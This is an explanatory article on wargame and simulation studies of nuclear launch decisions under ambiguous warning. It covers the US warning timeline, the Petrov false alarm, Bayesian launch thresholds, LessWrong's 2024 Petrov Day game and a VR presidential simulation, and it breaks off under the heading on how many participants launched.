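# Wargame experiments on nuclear launch decisions under ambiguous warning

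## Attack warnings, launch decisions and the use of wargames

In wargame experiments on nuclear launch decisions, people play leaders, advisers or officers in a simulated nuclear crisis, receive reports of an attack, and decide whether to fire. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people in assigned roles make decisions that affect the game. The experiments focus on ambiguous warning, which is evidence of attack that is incomplete, unreliable or inconsistent with other evidence. Their results conflict. Nobody launched in some games, but most participants launched in a virtual-reality study that put them in the place of a president facing incoming missiles.

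The United States and Russia have both kept missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning, and both countries' warning systems have produced false alarms. If people reliably hold fire when the evidence of an attack is poor, then a human decision-maker is a safeguard that automated retaliation (a system that launches, or releases authority to launch, when preset conditions are met) might remove. Whether people do hold fire is an open question, and knowing what a leader would see, and when, helps in studying it.

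### From detection to a president's order

Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and staff that detect and report a possible missile attack. It is part of nuclear command and control (NC3), which includes all the people, sensors and communications involved in ordering, releasing or withholding nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timetable for that system, in minutes from the launch of a Russian missile.

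About a minute after Russian missiles launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of their exhaust. By minute 4, warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack) and at Strategic Command (which runs US nuclear forces) must report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat. If they report medium or high confidence, officers call the president and connect advisers to a conference call. Around minute 9, the head of Strategic Command describes the threat, lists the options for retaliation with their likely casualties, and recommends one. The president has until about minute 17 to choose, then proves his identity with a code. Crews receive and check the order, US land-based missiles start leaving their silos at minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode from minute 27.

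Blair puts the first radar detection between minutes 10 and 15, so on his schedule a president hears the options for retaliation before radar, the second kind of sensor, has detected anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the time left to think at less than 10 minutes, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two or three minutes at best.

All of this assumes missiles launched from Russian territory, which take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from submarines close to the US coast might take half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. In that case, the first warheads would land before Blair's 17 minutes had passed.

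Waiting for radar matters because satellites and radar work on different physical principles. Satellites sense heat, and sunlight or a fire can look like a rocket motor, whereas radar tracks solid objects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, called this double check, known as dual phenomenology, a "critical design feature". It also explained that false indications never stop because engineers must make the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also detect much that is not a launch.

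Staff evaluated these indications in three levels of conference. Duty officers held the lowest, the missile display conference, 1,544 times in 1979 for routine matters and another 78 times for detections that might have threatened North America. The second level, which brought in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met four times between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980. As of October 1980, nobody had convened the third, which would have brought in the president.

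One of the four was caused by a hardware fault. On 3 June 1980 a bad circuit at NORAD began putting the digit 2 where zeros belonged in messages reporting the number of incoming missiles to other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes the staff concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. Hart and Goldwater thought the staff had performed well, but asked whether they would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

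### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

Launch on warning means firing back after a reported attack but before any warhead has landed. US officials prefer to call this "launch under attack." Riding out an attack means waiting until detonations are confirmed before deciding whether to retaliate.

The case for launching early rests on fear of a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at the opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. Missiles in silos cannot move, so a leader who waits may lose them. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, one of the declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), already favoured a "fire on warning" doctrine against submarine-launched missiles. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains the strategic reasoning. An opponent who expects the silos to be empty gains less by striking first,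 and the owner of vulnerable missiles feels less pressure to use them before a war has begun. The drawback, in his account, is that the whole organisation has to favour a quick response, based on information that comes only from the warning system.

Submarines at sea weaken the case for launching before an attack lands, since most would survive a first strike. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* lists three former heads of Strategic Command who want the United States to give up that option. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues for retaliating only after a detonation, and adds that one country could adopt this rule even if its adversary did not. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of keeping prompt launch reply that a president already has options to delay, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

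A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons fire when the leadership orders it (positive control) and never fire otherwise (negative control). Locks, codes and two-person rules serve negative control. Both kinds of control can work and still allow the case that the experiments study, in which a president believes a false alarm and gives a genuine order, and the crews carry it out correctly. Podvig calls false warning the hardest accident to guard against, because an unauthorised launch looks abnormal from inside the system, whereas a launch on a false alarm follows the same steps as a launch on a true one. Preventing such a launch therefore depends on the judgement of the people who read the warning.

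### The Petrov false alarm

The most famous example of such judgement came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites. A siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. More alarms followed, until the display showed five missiles coming from the United States, with the reliability of the alert at its highest level. Petrov called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction, as he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

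Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, traced the likely cause to the alignment of the sun, the Montana missile fields and the satellite near the equinox. High clouds reflected sunlight into a sensor built to detect rocket exhaust.

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He did not fully trust the new satellites. The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so cleanly that he grew suspicious of it. Finally, the radar operators saw nothing. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because ground radars can see a missile only after it has risen above their horizon. Forden and colleagues estimated that the radars would give up to 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so even in a real attack the radar screens would have been empty for the first quarter of an hour.

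According to Chatham House, the London institute, Petrov also checked readings from other satellites in the Oko system, and they matched the false alarm.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He had no power to launch anything, though retellings often say he refused to start a war. He also did not describe his choice as a moral one. In the interview behind the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said that there had been no time to think about starting a world war, and that he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was."

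Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. Forden and colleagues think the alerts may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov remembered officers there calling him for more information. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the same interviewer that Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars anyway. Russia's mission to the United Nations went further in a statement quoted by RFE/RL, denying that either country would even consider using nuclear weapons on data from one system. Both sources have an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the two-sensor logic of the American system. The case is good evidence that an officer can doubt a machine's output under pressure, but it doesn't establish what a leader would do once those doubts were gone.

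### What one alarm proves

Petrov put the odds at 50/50. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what the odds ought to be if the reliability of the sensors is known. Write A for "an attack is under way" and W for "the sensor raises an alarm". Then

$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W \mid A)\,P(A) + P(W \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

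The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose that the probability of an attack before the alarm is 1 in 10,000, that the sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. Over ten million occasions, there would be 1,000 attacks, and 990 of them would set off the alarm. The alarm would also go off on 9,999 of the 9,999,000 occasions without an attack. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. Most alarms would be false even though the sensor rarely errs, because attacks are much rarer than its errors.

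If a second sensor of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, an alarm from it multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, and the absence of an alarm divides them by about 100. The right-hand column shows the same calculations for a severe crisis in which the chance of an attack was already 1 in 100 before any alarm.

| Evidence | Prior 1 in 10,000 | Prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
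| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| One alarm, second independent sensor silent | 0.1% | 9% |
| One alarm, second independent sensor agrees | 99% | 99.99% |
| One alarm, second sensor agrees but shares the first one's fault | about 9% | about 91% |

The last row is Petrov's satellite check. If whatever fools the first sensor also fools the second, the second alarm adds almost no evidence, because it would have come even without an attack. The same is true of screens that draw on one computer. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape of a massive Soviet attack into the NORAD system, and every display downstream of that computer would have shown the same raid. According to Forden and colleagues, US leaders discovered the mistake when they looked at the raw satellite data and found no launches.

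In practice, the absence of a detection has been the more useful signal. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms, three of which were resolved because satellites showed no massive attack. But the absence of a detection is evidence only against attacks that the sensor could have detected. In January 1995, Russian radars misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as a US submarine missile, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Russia's satellites detected no launch from the American silos, which they covered, and this ruled out a strike from there. It was only weak evidence against a submarine launch, because the satellites did not reliably cover the oceans.

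The right-hand column also shows how much depends on conditions before the alarm. Some analysts have argued that no leader would believe a warning of a surprise attack in peacetime. Podvig only partly agrees, because relations between states can deteriorate within days and a severe enough accident can change the context by itself.

### The launch threshold

A probability does not settle what to do. The launch threshold is the probability of a real attack above which a decision-maker would launch, and it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let C be the loss from launching on a false alarm, and L the loss avoided by launching on a real one. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, launching carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)C and holding fire an expected loss of *p*L. Launching is the lesser loss when

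$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If C is 20 times L, it is 20/21, or about 95%. With the invented sensors above, a single alarm in peacetime falls far short of that threshold, but two independent alarms pass it. A single alarm would also pass it if the prior were about 1 in 50. If C is 100 times L, the threshold rises to just above 99%, and even two agreeing sensors in peacetime are no longer enough.

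L is only what a leader gains by retaliating now instead of later or never. Retaliating now uses missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, gets the order out while someone is alive to give it, and perhaps destroys some enemy weapons before they are fired. L is easy to overestimate because it excludes the destruction of the country by warheads already in flight, which retaliation cannot stop. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations in which hundreds of US silo missiles survive a Russian first strike. If those simulations are right, L is small and the threshold is high. For someone who sees no value in retaliation once deterrence has failed, L is zero and the threshold is 100%.

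A player in an experiment may decide not to launch because the warning looks false, or because no warning would be enough. Only the first player will launch once the sensors agree, but a count of launches does not distinguish between them.

The rule allows only two choices, but a real president has more. He could wait five minutes for the radars, order a limited response, or give the delayed order that Falcone and colleagues recommend under the name "decide under attack". Under a delayed order, the strike goes ahead later if the president dies or loses contact, and he can cancel it if the alarm proves false. Waiting for proof depends on sensors that can supply it, and War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* counts space-based detectors of nuclear explosions among the parts of attack warning. The rule also considers only what happens after the alarm, although a known readiness to fire promptly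 may make a real attack less likely in the first place. The best choice after an alarm may therefore differ from the best policy for deterring an attack. Most importantly, the rule takes *p* as given. No one has measured how the warning sensors perform in a real attack, and no leader would have an agreed figure for the prior probability of one.

### Why researchers use games

There is almost no data on what people do at the end of this sequence, because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, give this absence of cases as the reason nuclear strategists have long relied on gaming. False alarms are no substitute, since most ended with officers far below the level of a president. A false alarm that led to a launch would also have been recorded as a war, so a list of near misses includes only cases of restraint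 and cannot show how common restraint is.

Some wargames are meant to teach, and others to answer a research question. The traditional research game is the seminar game, in which officials or experts sit round a table, a control team describes a crisis, and the players argue out their moves. The team runs it once or a few times. A seminar game reveals more about why players make their choices than about how often they would make them. The discussion shows which reports players discounted and how they changed each other's minds, which is why Panda and Reddie regard the debrief afterwards as essential. A seminar game cannot show that any one feature of the scenario caused the outcome, because the team does not vary those features.

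In a quasi-experimental wargame, researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature between groups, such as the reliability of a sensor or the state of a command system, so that they can compare outcomes. This requires many participants. With six players to a team, every six recruits yield only one team decision, and a small number of decisions supports only loose conclusions. For example, if teams had a 14% chance of launching in each game, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no launches in 20 games.

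A virtual reality headset puts a single participant inside the crisis, with an alarm, a clock and officers waiting for an answer. Every participant can receive the same script, timed to the second, which few table games achieve. Participants also feel the time pressure instead of having it described to them. They usually decide alone, without the advisers' arguments and second thoughts that a real conference might bring.

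Survey respondents only read a paragraph about a crisis and say what they would do or approve of. Researchers can randomly assign versions of the paragraph to thousands of people, so surveys are the best of these methods for detecting small effects. They are less realistic, however, because the answers have no consequences. Panda and Reddie argue that games are more realistic because players have to deal with the consequences of their decisions. Those consequences still exist only within the game.

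## Games in which isolated players receive conflicting signs of attack

People usually settle an unclear warning by checking with someone else. In June 1980, NORAD staff recognised a fault partly because different command posts had different numbers. In a few games, players must judge a warning alone or nearly alone. Nobody launched in a 2024 online game that has an unusually full public record. Responses varied in an older laboratory study, and someone fired in another online game.

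### An attack from an unidentified source

By the 1960s, researchers were studying nuclear decisions by having people play the governments of invented countries. In 1964, Raser and Crow used one such exercise, the Inter-Nation Simulation, to study the capacity to delay a response to an attack. In *Counterattack or Delay*, Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974) re-analysed a series of simulation runs in which a nation had warning of an imminent strategic attack but did not know who was behind it, to find out what determined whether it counterattacked or delayed.

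Seven variables appeared important: whether the nation had a system that would let its weapons survive an attack, its economic strength, its military strength, how tense the decision-makers thought the world was, how ambiguous they found the situation, their style of deciding, and their self-esteem.

A leader who doesn't know who is attacking will find it harder to reach the threshold for launching, because firing at an innocent country is a mistake even if the attack is real. The leader therefore has to judge how likely it is that the country being targeted is the attacker. If an attack is certain but three countries are equally likely to have started it, that probability is only 33% for each. A leader with a threshold of 95% would have to wait for evidence that pointed to one of them.

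Having weapons that can survive an attack, such as submarines at sea, should also make leaders more willing to wait. But Hermann and colleagues concluded that stable deterrence in an extreme crisis depends on more than invulnerable weapons. One of the other factors they listed was the ambiguity that decision-makers perceived. Two people can perceive different amounts of ambiguity in the same report, so leaders with equally safe weapons and the same warning may make different choices.

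These results are better treated as leads than as settled findings. The runs covered many variables, and testing that many turns up some associations by chance. If researchers tested 40 variables that had no effect, each at the usual 5% level, about two would still appear statistically significant. New games that varied only weapon survivability, or only the ambiguity of the warning, would be a stronger test.

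### The rules of the 2024 Petrov Day game

LessWrong is an online forum where people discuss topics such as reasoning and decision-making. Its members mark Petrov Day, the anniversary of the 1983 false alarm, every 26 September, and its staff have often run a game for the occasion. The staff's post *[Completed] The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* (2024) gives the rules for that year's game. The game divided more than 300 volunteers between two imaginary countries, East Wrong and West Wrong. Each country had five generals, one warning officer and about 150 citizens.

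The generals of each country talked to one another in a private war room. All ten generals also shared a diplomatic channel, which the citizens and the warning officers could read but not write in. The officers were not allowed to talk to the generals or the citizens. Only they saw the sensor readings, an hourly count of incoming missiles. After each reading, they had ten minutes to send their generals one of two messages, "all clear" or "incoming nukes".

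The sensors always showed some missiles. The rules described the counts as random, with higher numbers more likely if a war had begun. An officer therefore had two kinds of evidence: a count that might mean an attack, and a public conversation that might show whether the generals were planning one.

Any general could launch without anyone else's consent. Missiles took 90 minutes to arrive, and the game ended when they did. A country under attack could fire back only while the missiles were in the air, so every retaliation would have been a launch on warning.

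The stakes were mostly karma, the points that LessWrong users normally gain or lose through other users' votes.

| Outcome | Each general | Each citizen | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody strikes | +100 | 0 | None |
| One country strikes: the attackers | +1,000 | +25 | The front page honours them for a week |
| One country strikes: the victims | −300 | −50 | None |
| Both countries strike | −300 | −50 | All participants lose the front page for 48 hours, and the generals carry a mushroom-cloud badge for a month |

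Arnold (2024) explains in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* that he deliberately weighted the rewards towards a strike. He wanted the generals to have a legitimate reason to launch, so that holding fire would be a decision rather than a ritual.

The game began shortly after noon, Pacific time, and ended at 6:08 pm. Both warning officers sent "all clear" in every report the organisers counted, and no general fired. Each officer earned 1,000 points at 200 per correct report, which comes to five correct reports each.

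### What a strike was worth

The payoffs show how tempting a launch was. Let *r* be the probability that the other country notices a strike and fires back in time. If the other country has no plans to strike first, a general who launches can expect

$$1000(1-r) - 300r = 1000 - 1300r$$

points, against 100 for peace. Launching pays better whenever *r* is below 900/1300, or about 69%.

The poor sensors made *r* smaller. As an invented example, suppose an officer had a 70% chance of recognising a real attack and his generals had a 70% chance of firing back when he reported one. Then *r* would be 49%, and a strike would be worth 363 points on average, more than three times the reward for peace.

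Just after 3 pm, the generals promised in the diplomatic channel to tell the other side if anyone had fired. If they kept that promise, a victim would learn of every strike without relying on sensors, and *r* would depend only on the willingness to retaliate. In the example, *r* rises to 70% and the value of a strike drops to 90 points, slightly less than the value of peace. According to Arnold's retrospective, the promise was meant to remove any incentive to strike and get away with it. A real officer who made such a promise would be offering to betray his own side in wartime.

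Retaliation earned no points. A general under attack lost 300 points whether or not he fired back, and firing back also took the front page away from everyone and earned him the badge. Since even a justified launch avoided no loss, no evidence of attack could have met the launch threshold of a player who counted only points. The deterrent to a first strike was the belief that players would retaliate anyway.

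The rules could also reward a mistaken launch. A general who launched on a false report would have made an unprovoked first strike, for which the rules offered up to 1,000 points, whereas a real leader would have started a nuclear war for nothing. A false alarm would have given generals who cared only about karma a convenient excuse to launch.

Readers of the rules noticed several of these oddities. One worked out that the generals could toss a coin to decide which country would strike, with the losers agreeing not to respond. Each general would then gain an average of 350 points, more than the reward for peace. Another replied that each citizen would lose an average of 12.5 points, so the players as a group would do much worse than under peace. A third asked about missiles fired after 4:30 pm, which would still be in the air at the scheduled end of the game and might earn a reward without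 landing. No general tried either scheme.

A general who expected to keep using the forum had reasons to hold fire that are not in the table. The organisers had announced that they would publish the generals' names the next day, and citizens discussed how to punish anyone who got them nuked. One proposed mass downvoting of the offenders' posts. Another calculated that 150 citizens with ten downvotes each could more than wipe out the 1,000-point karma bonus. The staff forbade mass downvoting but allowed angry comments.

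### The warning officers and the discarded report

The officers had a different problem from the generals. They gained 200 points for a correct report and lost 300 for a wrong one. If *p* is the probability that an attack is under way, reporting an attack is the better choice when

$$200p - 300(1-p) > 200(1-p) - 300p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

One commenter on Arnold's retrospective argued that *p* could never get that high, because an officer would make at most seven reports, at most one of them could coincide with a real attack, and nobody had told the officers how the sensor generated its numbers. The commenter concluded that the best strategy was to send "all clear" every time and ignore the counts. A reply proposed awarding 50 points for a correct "all clear" and 300 for a correct report of an attack, and deducting the same amounts when those messages were wrong.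 That would have made "all clear" reports less rewarding, but the break-even probability would have stayed at 50%, because each message would still earn as many points when right as it lost when wrong.

One of the two officers used the counts. A little after 1 pm, the whole site went down for about an hour, and the officers missed a reporting window. During the outage, this officer messaged a moderator and asked him to report incoming missiles if the count was above a certain number. The organisers, unaware of this message, decided to leave the window out of the game. Afterwards they checked the list of numbers the software drew its counts from and found that the officer's rule had about a 40% chance of producing a false report of an attack. A member of the team put the chance at about 50% in the comments.

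The officers could reasonably infer from the instructions that they should apply a threshold to the count. They had learned in their briefing that the sensor would often show low numbers when nothing was happening, which suggests that a high number is significant. But the list also contained high numbers, and one reading they received later was absurdly large.

If counts above the officer's number occur in 40% of peaceful hours, and in at most 100% of hours with an attack, a high count can multiply the odds of an attack by no more than 2.5. An officer who had put the chance of an attack at 5% should have raised that estimate to 12% at most. To pass 50%, he would have needed to start from at least 29%. The officer could not have calculated this at the time because he did not know how often the sensor gave high readings in peacetime.

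He later explained in the comments that, early in the game, he did not know whether a general could hide a launch from teammates. Once he learned that teammates would see any launch, and once the generals had staked their reputations on honest reporting, he considered the game "essentially over". From then on he sent "all clear" whatever the sensor showed. He added that the rule he left during the outage conflicted with his plan from before the game. He also said that the other officer, who presumably had the same information, had left no such rule.

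The same person reported on the basis of the count alone in one hour and disregarded it in later ones. By then he had learned more about the generals. He was also back at his console, where he could read the diplomatic channel before each report, whereas the moderator carrying out his instruction would have looked only at the count. The game's results are not enough to tell which change explains the difference, but either way his "all clear" reports came from what he knew about the people who might attack.

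The officers in this game were only partly isolated. They could not ask questions, but they could read what the generals said to one another across the border, and they trusted it. An officer in a real crisis would have less reason to trust such messages. Hermann, in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, expects an adversary in a crisis to use deception and misinformation. Reading the messages was useful in this game only because the generals did not lie, even though a false promise of peace followed by a strike could have earned them 1,000 points each.

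Nobody knows how the generals would have responded to a false report of an attack. It would have reached them around 2 pm, about an hour before they promised to tell each other of any launch. They could have asked the other side whether it had fired, but without that promise they would have had less reason to believe the answer. The team member who gave the 50% estimate said that players had committed themselves to a counterstrike, but that he was unsure what would have happened. If there was an even chance that at least one of the five generals would have launched in response, the officer's rule alone gave the game about a 20% chance of ending in a launch.

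The outage also produced ambiguous evidence. LessWrong's notification software, not the game's code, had failed when the organisers added 300 observers to the diplomatic channel. One user who logged on during the outage thought that someone had launched.

### Games in which somebody fired

Another Petrov Day game ended with a strike. It took place in a Facebook group of about 1,600 people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and effort. The organiser offered to give $100 each to the Against Malaria Foundation and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. Any member could "nuke" one charity by posting a comment, and the rest of the group then had 20 minutes to nuke the second in return. If only one charity was nuked, it received nothing and the other received $300. If both were nuked, neither received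 anything.

Members launched ten attacks and called off nine by deleting their comments before the 20 minutes were up. Several times, someone answered an attack with a counterattack and promised to withdraw it if the first attacker withdrew his. One of these exchanges came within about ten seconds of taking effect. Late in the evening, a member attacked the research institute and announced he was going to bed. Nobody retaliated, and the malaria charity received $300.

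The incentives were close to those on LessWrong. For someone who cared about only one of the charities, attacking the other was worth an expected 300(1 − *r*) dollars, where *r* is the chance of retaliation, compared with 100 dollars for peace. Attacking therefore paid if *r* was below 67%, close to the 69% threshold for the generals. Something else must explain the difference in outcome.

One candidate is the number of people who could act alone. If every person in a group has the same small and independent probability *q* of launching, the probability that at least one of *N* people launches is

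$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If *q* were one in a thousand, at least one of ten generals would launch 1% of the time, and at least one of 1,600 people would launch about 80% of the time. Decision theorists call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can take an action alone, the more likely someone is to take it, even if nearly everyone thinks it is a bad idea. In a small example from the LessWrong game, a commenter on *[Completed] The 2024 Petrov Day Scenario* considered opening a prediction market on whether anyone would launch, but decided against it because the bets might give a general a reason to fire. Someone else opened one anyway and later cancelled it.

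An attacker in the donation game could also launch as a threat and then cancel, which made launching much less consequential than it was for the generals. The organiser acknowledged that real missiles cannot be recalled, so the nine withdrawn attacks resemble threats more than decisions to launch.

Even the successful attack is poor evidence of recklessness. It raised the total donation from $200 to $300, and the attacker promised that if nobody retaliated he would give the institute $50 of his own, which his employer would double. If he paid, both charities received at least as much as they would have without an attack. On LessWrong, by contrast, a one-sided strike would have lowered the players' total, mainly because of the losses to the 150 citizens on the losing side.

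Some of LessWrong's own games have also ended with a launch. In some earlier years, a launch would have taken down the site's front page for all users. In the discussion under Arnold's retrospective, one participant recalled that this happened in 2020 because of "an adversarial third-party". A member who commented on the 2024 rules recalled that badly written code launched missiles by accident in 2022. The 2020 case illustrates the risk that outsiders will manipulate people with launch codes, and the 2022 case concerns software faults, so neither is good evidence that a player weighed the warning and chose to attack.

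The 2023 event tested willingness to act alone, but involved no missiles. The staff asked many users to choose the most important virtue of Petrov Day, then told them they were in the minority and could choose the next year's virtue for everyone by clicking a link. At least two people clicked. One of them defended this as a split-second judgement and said she did not want to train herself to prefer inaction, since she was usually too slow in emergencies. She later added that she had misread the message, and that the lesson was to re-examine a quick decision before becoming attached to it.

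### How much a count of zero can show

It is tempting to read the 2024 result as showing that people do not launch on a bad warning. A count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that every game has the same probability *q* of ending in a launch, and that the games are independent of one another. The probability of *n* games in a row without a launch is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability falls to 5%:

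$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Games, none with a launch | Highest launch rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 games, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of games. A single peaceful game provides almost no evidence, since a design that led to war nine times out of ten would still sometimes end peacefully. Even 299 peaceful games would not rule out a launch rate of 1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one launch over 20 alarms would be 18%.

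The bound is a worst case, and a best guess would be lower. One traditional method, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes that every launch rate is equally likely before the first game. After *n* games without a launch, it estimates the chance of a launch in the next game as 1/(*n* + 2), which is 33% after one game and 4.5% after twenty. The estimate after one game comes mostly from the starting assumption.

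The ten generals should not be counted as ten separate cases, even though doing so would lower the bound from 95% to 26%. They shared war rooms, read the same messages and made promises to one another. If one had talked the others into a strike, several might have fired at once, and in the actual game each promise of peace made the next one easier. Their decisions therefore provide much less information than those of ten people in separate rooms.

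The chance that a given player launches is also different from the chance that a game includes a launch. If each of the ten generals had an independent 7% chance of launching during the afternoon, the game would still end without a launch almost half the time. As a rough comparison, the donation game's ten attacks came from at most ten of the group's 1,600 members, or about 0.6%. At that rate, ten generals would get through an afternoon without a launch about 94% of the time. Many members probably never saw the post, so the rate among those who did was higher. If only 100 saw it, the rate could have been as high as 10%, and ten generals would then avoid a launch about 35% of the time. One game could therefore end in a strike and the other without one even if the same kind of people played both.

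Finally, a count of zero depends on which cases the researchers include. The organisers had an innocent reason to leave out the missed window, and they decided to do so before they knew about the officer's rule. If they had let the moderator follow the rule, the record might easily have contained a false report of an attack. A researcher who planned to publish a launch rate would have to decide in advance how to treat technical failures, because a communications failure is one of the situations in which a false report is most likely.

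### Low stakes, volunteers and the knowledge that it is a game

The players' choices on LessWrong can still be useful as evidence even though nobody dies if a general makes a mistake. The launch threshold depends only on the ratio of two losses, so a game that made both a million times smaller would have the same threshold. The problem with the 2024 game is that it changed the ratio, because retaliation brought no benefit and an unprovoked strike could bring a reward.

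Arnold partly answers the complaint that the payoffs are unrealistic. He wanted them to reflect both the harm of a nuclear war and the competition over time that leads countries to build and deploy nuclear weapons despite that harm. This is a fair defence of giving the generals some reason to strike. It does not justify the payoffs for the warning officers or for retaliation, which determine how strong a warning has to be before anyone acts on it.

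He also objects to the idea that a loss is unreal because it occurs in a game. In earlier years, taking down the front page would have inconvenienced tens of thousands of people, whether or not the person responsible thought of it as play. The argument applies less to 2024, when he had deliberately limited the damage to the about 300 people who had signed up.

Small stakes might still change behaviour by removing fear. Some players did report strain. One officer, playing in another time zone on a few hours' sleep, found the game very stressful at times. The general called Andropov lost interest in the contest at around 2:30 pm but stayed tense, wrote a grim song about nuclear winter and cried for the first time in weeks. He said a player can be more than 90% sure of a good outcome and still feel stress, especially when the theme is nuclear war. But these players were reacting to the thought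 of a war. A leader who believed warheads were heading for his own city might react quite differently, and in either direction.

The choice of players is a more serious problem. The organisers offered roles to about 100 users, and the 13 who accepted were willing to give up most of a day to honour a man they admired for not reporting an attack. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for features of an experiment from which participants can infer what the experimenter hopes to see, and a launch button on Petrov Day is an extreme example. One commenter said that the answer "don't nuke them" was too deeply ingrained in the community for the game to work as a test, and that he had stopped following it after looking at the diplomatic channel.

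Two people disagreed with him. One pointed out that members had been just as confident before the site went down in 2020. The other cited the officer's rule, which had nearly produced a false report despite everyone's good intentions. The second reply is better, because the 2020 failure began with an outsider, while the officer's rule shows that a player who shares the community's values and wants to get the answer right can still set up a false alarm if he misunderstands his sensor. But the rule concerns a report of an attack, and the commenter's claim was about whether the generals would fire. The objection stands on that point, because people who have already decided never to launch provide no information about how a doubtful warning affects those who might.

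The game also lacked most of the pressures that Hermann thinks weaken restraint. He argues that leaders in a crisis discover weaknesses in their own forces, mistake the other side's precautions for preparations to attack, and make worse decisions as stress and fatigue accumulate. They may then conclude that their weapons will not survive a first strike and that war is coming anyway, which makes striking first look attractive. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but each step could be put into a game. The generals of East Wrong and West Wrong had no dispute with each other, no forces that the enemy could destroy before the end of the game, and no alerts to misread. They spent part of the afternoon exchanging songs. In feedback afterwards, one respondent complained about the lack of drama, and another asked for scenarios that would bring the two sides closer to the brink.

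## How options, advice and time pressure change the choice to launch

The generals of East Wrong and West Wrong had an afternoon to decide and a friendly opponent to talk to, but a president warned of incoming missiles would have minutes and would choose from a list of strikes written by others. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), built a virtual-reality simulation of the president's situation. Most participants in their studies reportedly launched. This is the best evidence against the idea that people in general refuse to fire on a doubtful warning.

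### A president's fifteen minutes in virtual reality

The simulation is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card of codes a president uses to prove his identity. One participant at a time puts on a headset and plays the president. The participant first takes the oath of office, according to *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's notes to a podcast interview with Weiner.

An alarm then sounds, and a voice announces a national emergency and tells the president to follow a military officer to a secure facility (D’Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). A digital clock there counts down from 15 minutes, and Strategic Command tells the president to decide before the time is up. Early-warning systems have reported nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but participants also hear that the report is uncertain and could be a false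 alarm.

The journalist Borger played the game in a Washington hotel and describes it in *15 minutes to save the world* (2021). Three sheets of paper on his desk each described a possible strike. The most moderate would kill at least five million people and the most comprehensive up to 45 million, the same range that IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* gives. He struggled to take in the details because people were shouting at him through his earpiece and from the screens.

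Riles puts the decision time at seven minutes, presumably because the evacuation and briefing use up the rest. Seven minutes is realistic because it is close to what Blair's timetable allows.

The countdown ends when it would be too late to launch the land-based missiles from their silos. Submarines could still retaliate after that, but someone listening to a countdown and several raised voices could easily mistake the deadline for the last chance to respond.

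The mildest strike would kill five million people. A participant who chooses it while believing there is a one in ten chance that the alarm is false accepts an average of 500,000 deaths from a mistaken launch. That figure excludes deaths in the war that the other country would probably start in reply.

### How many participants launched

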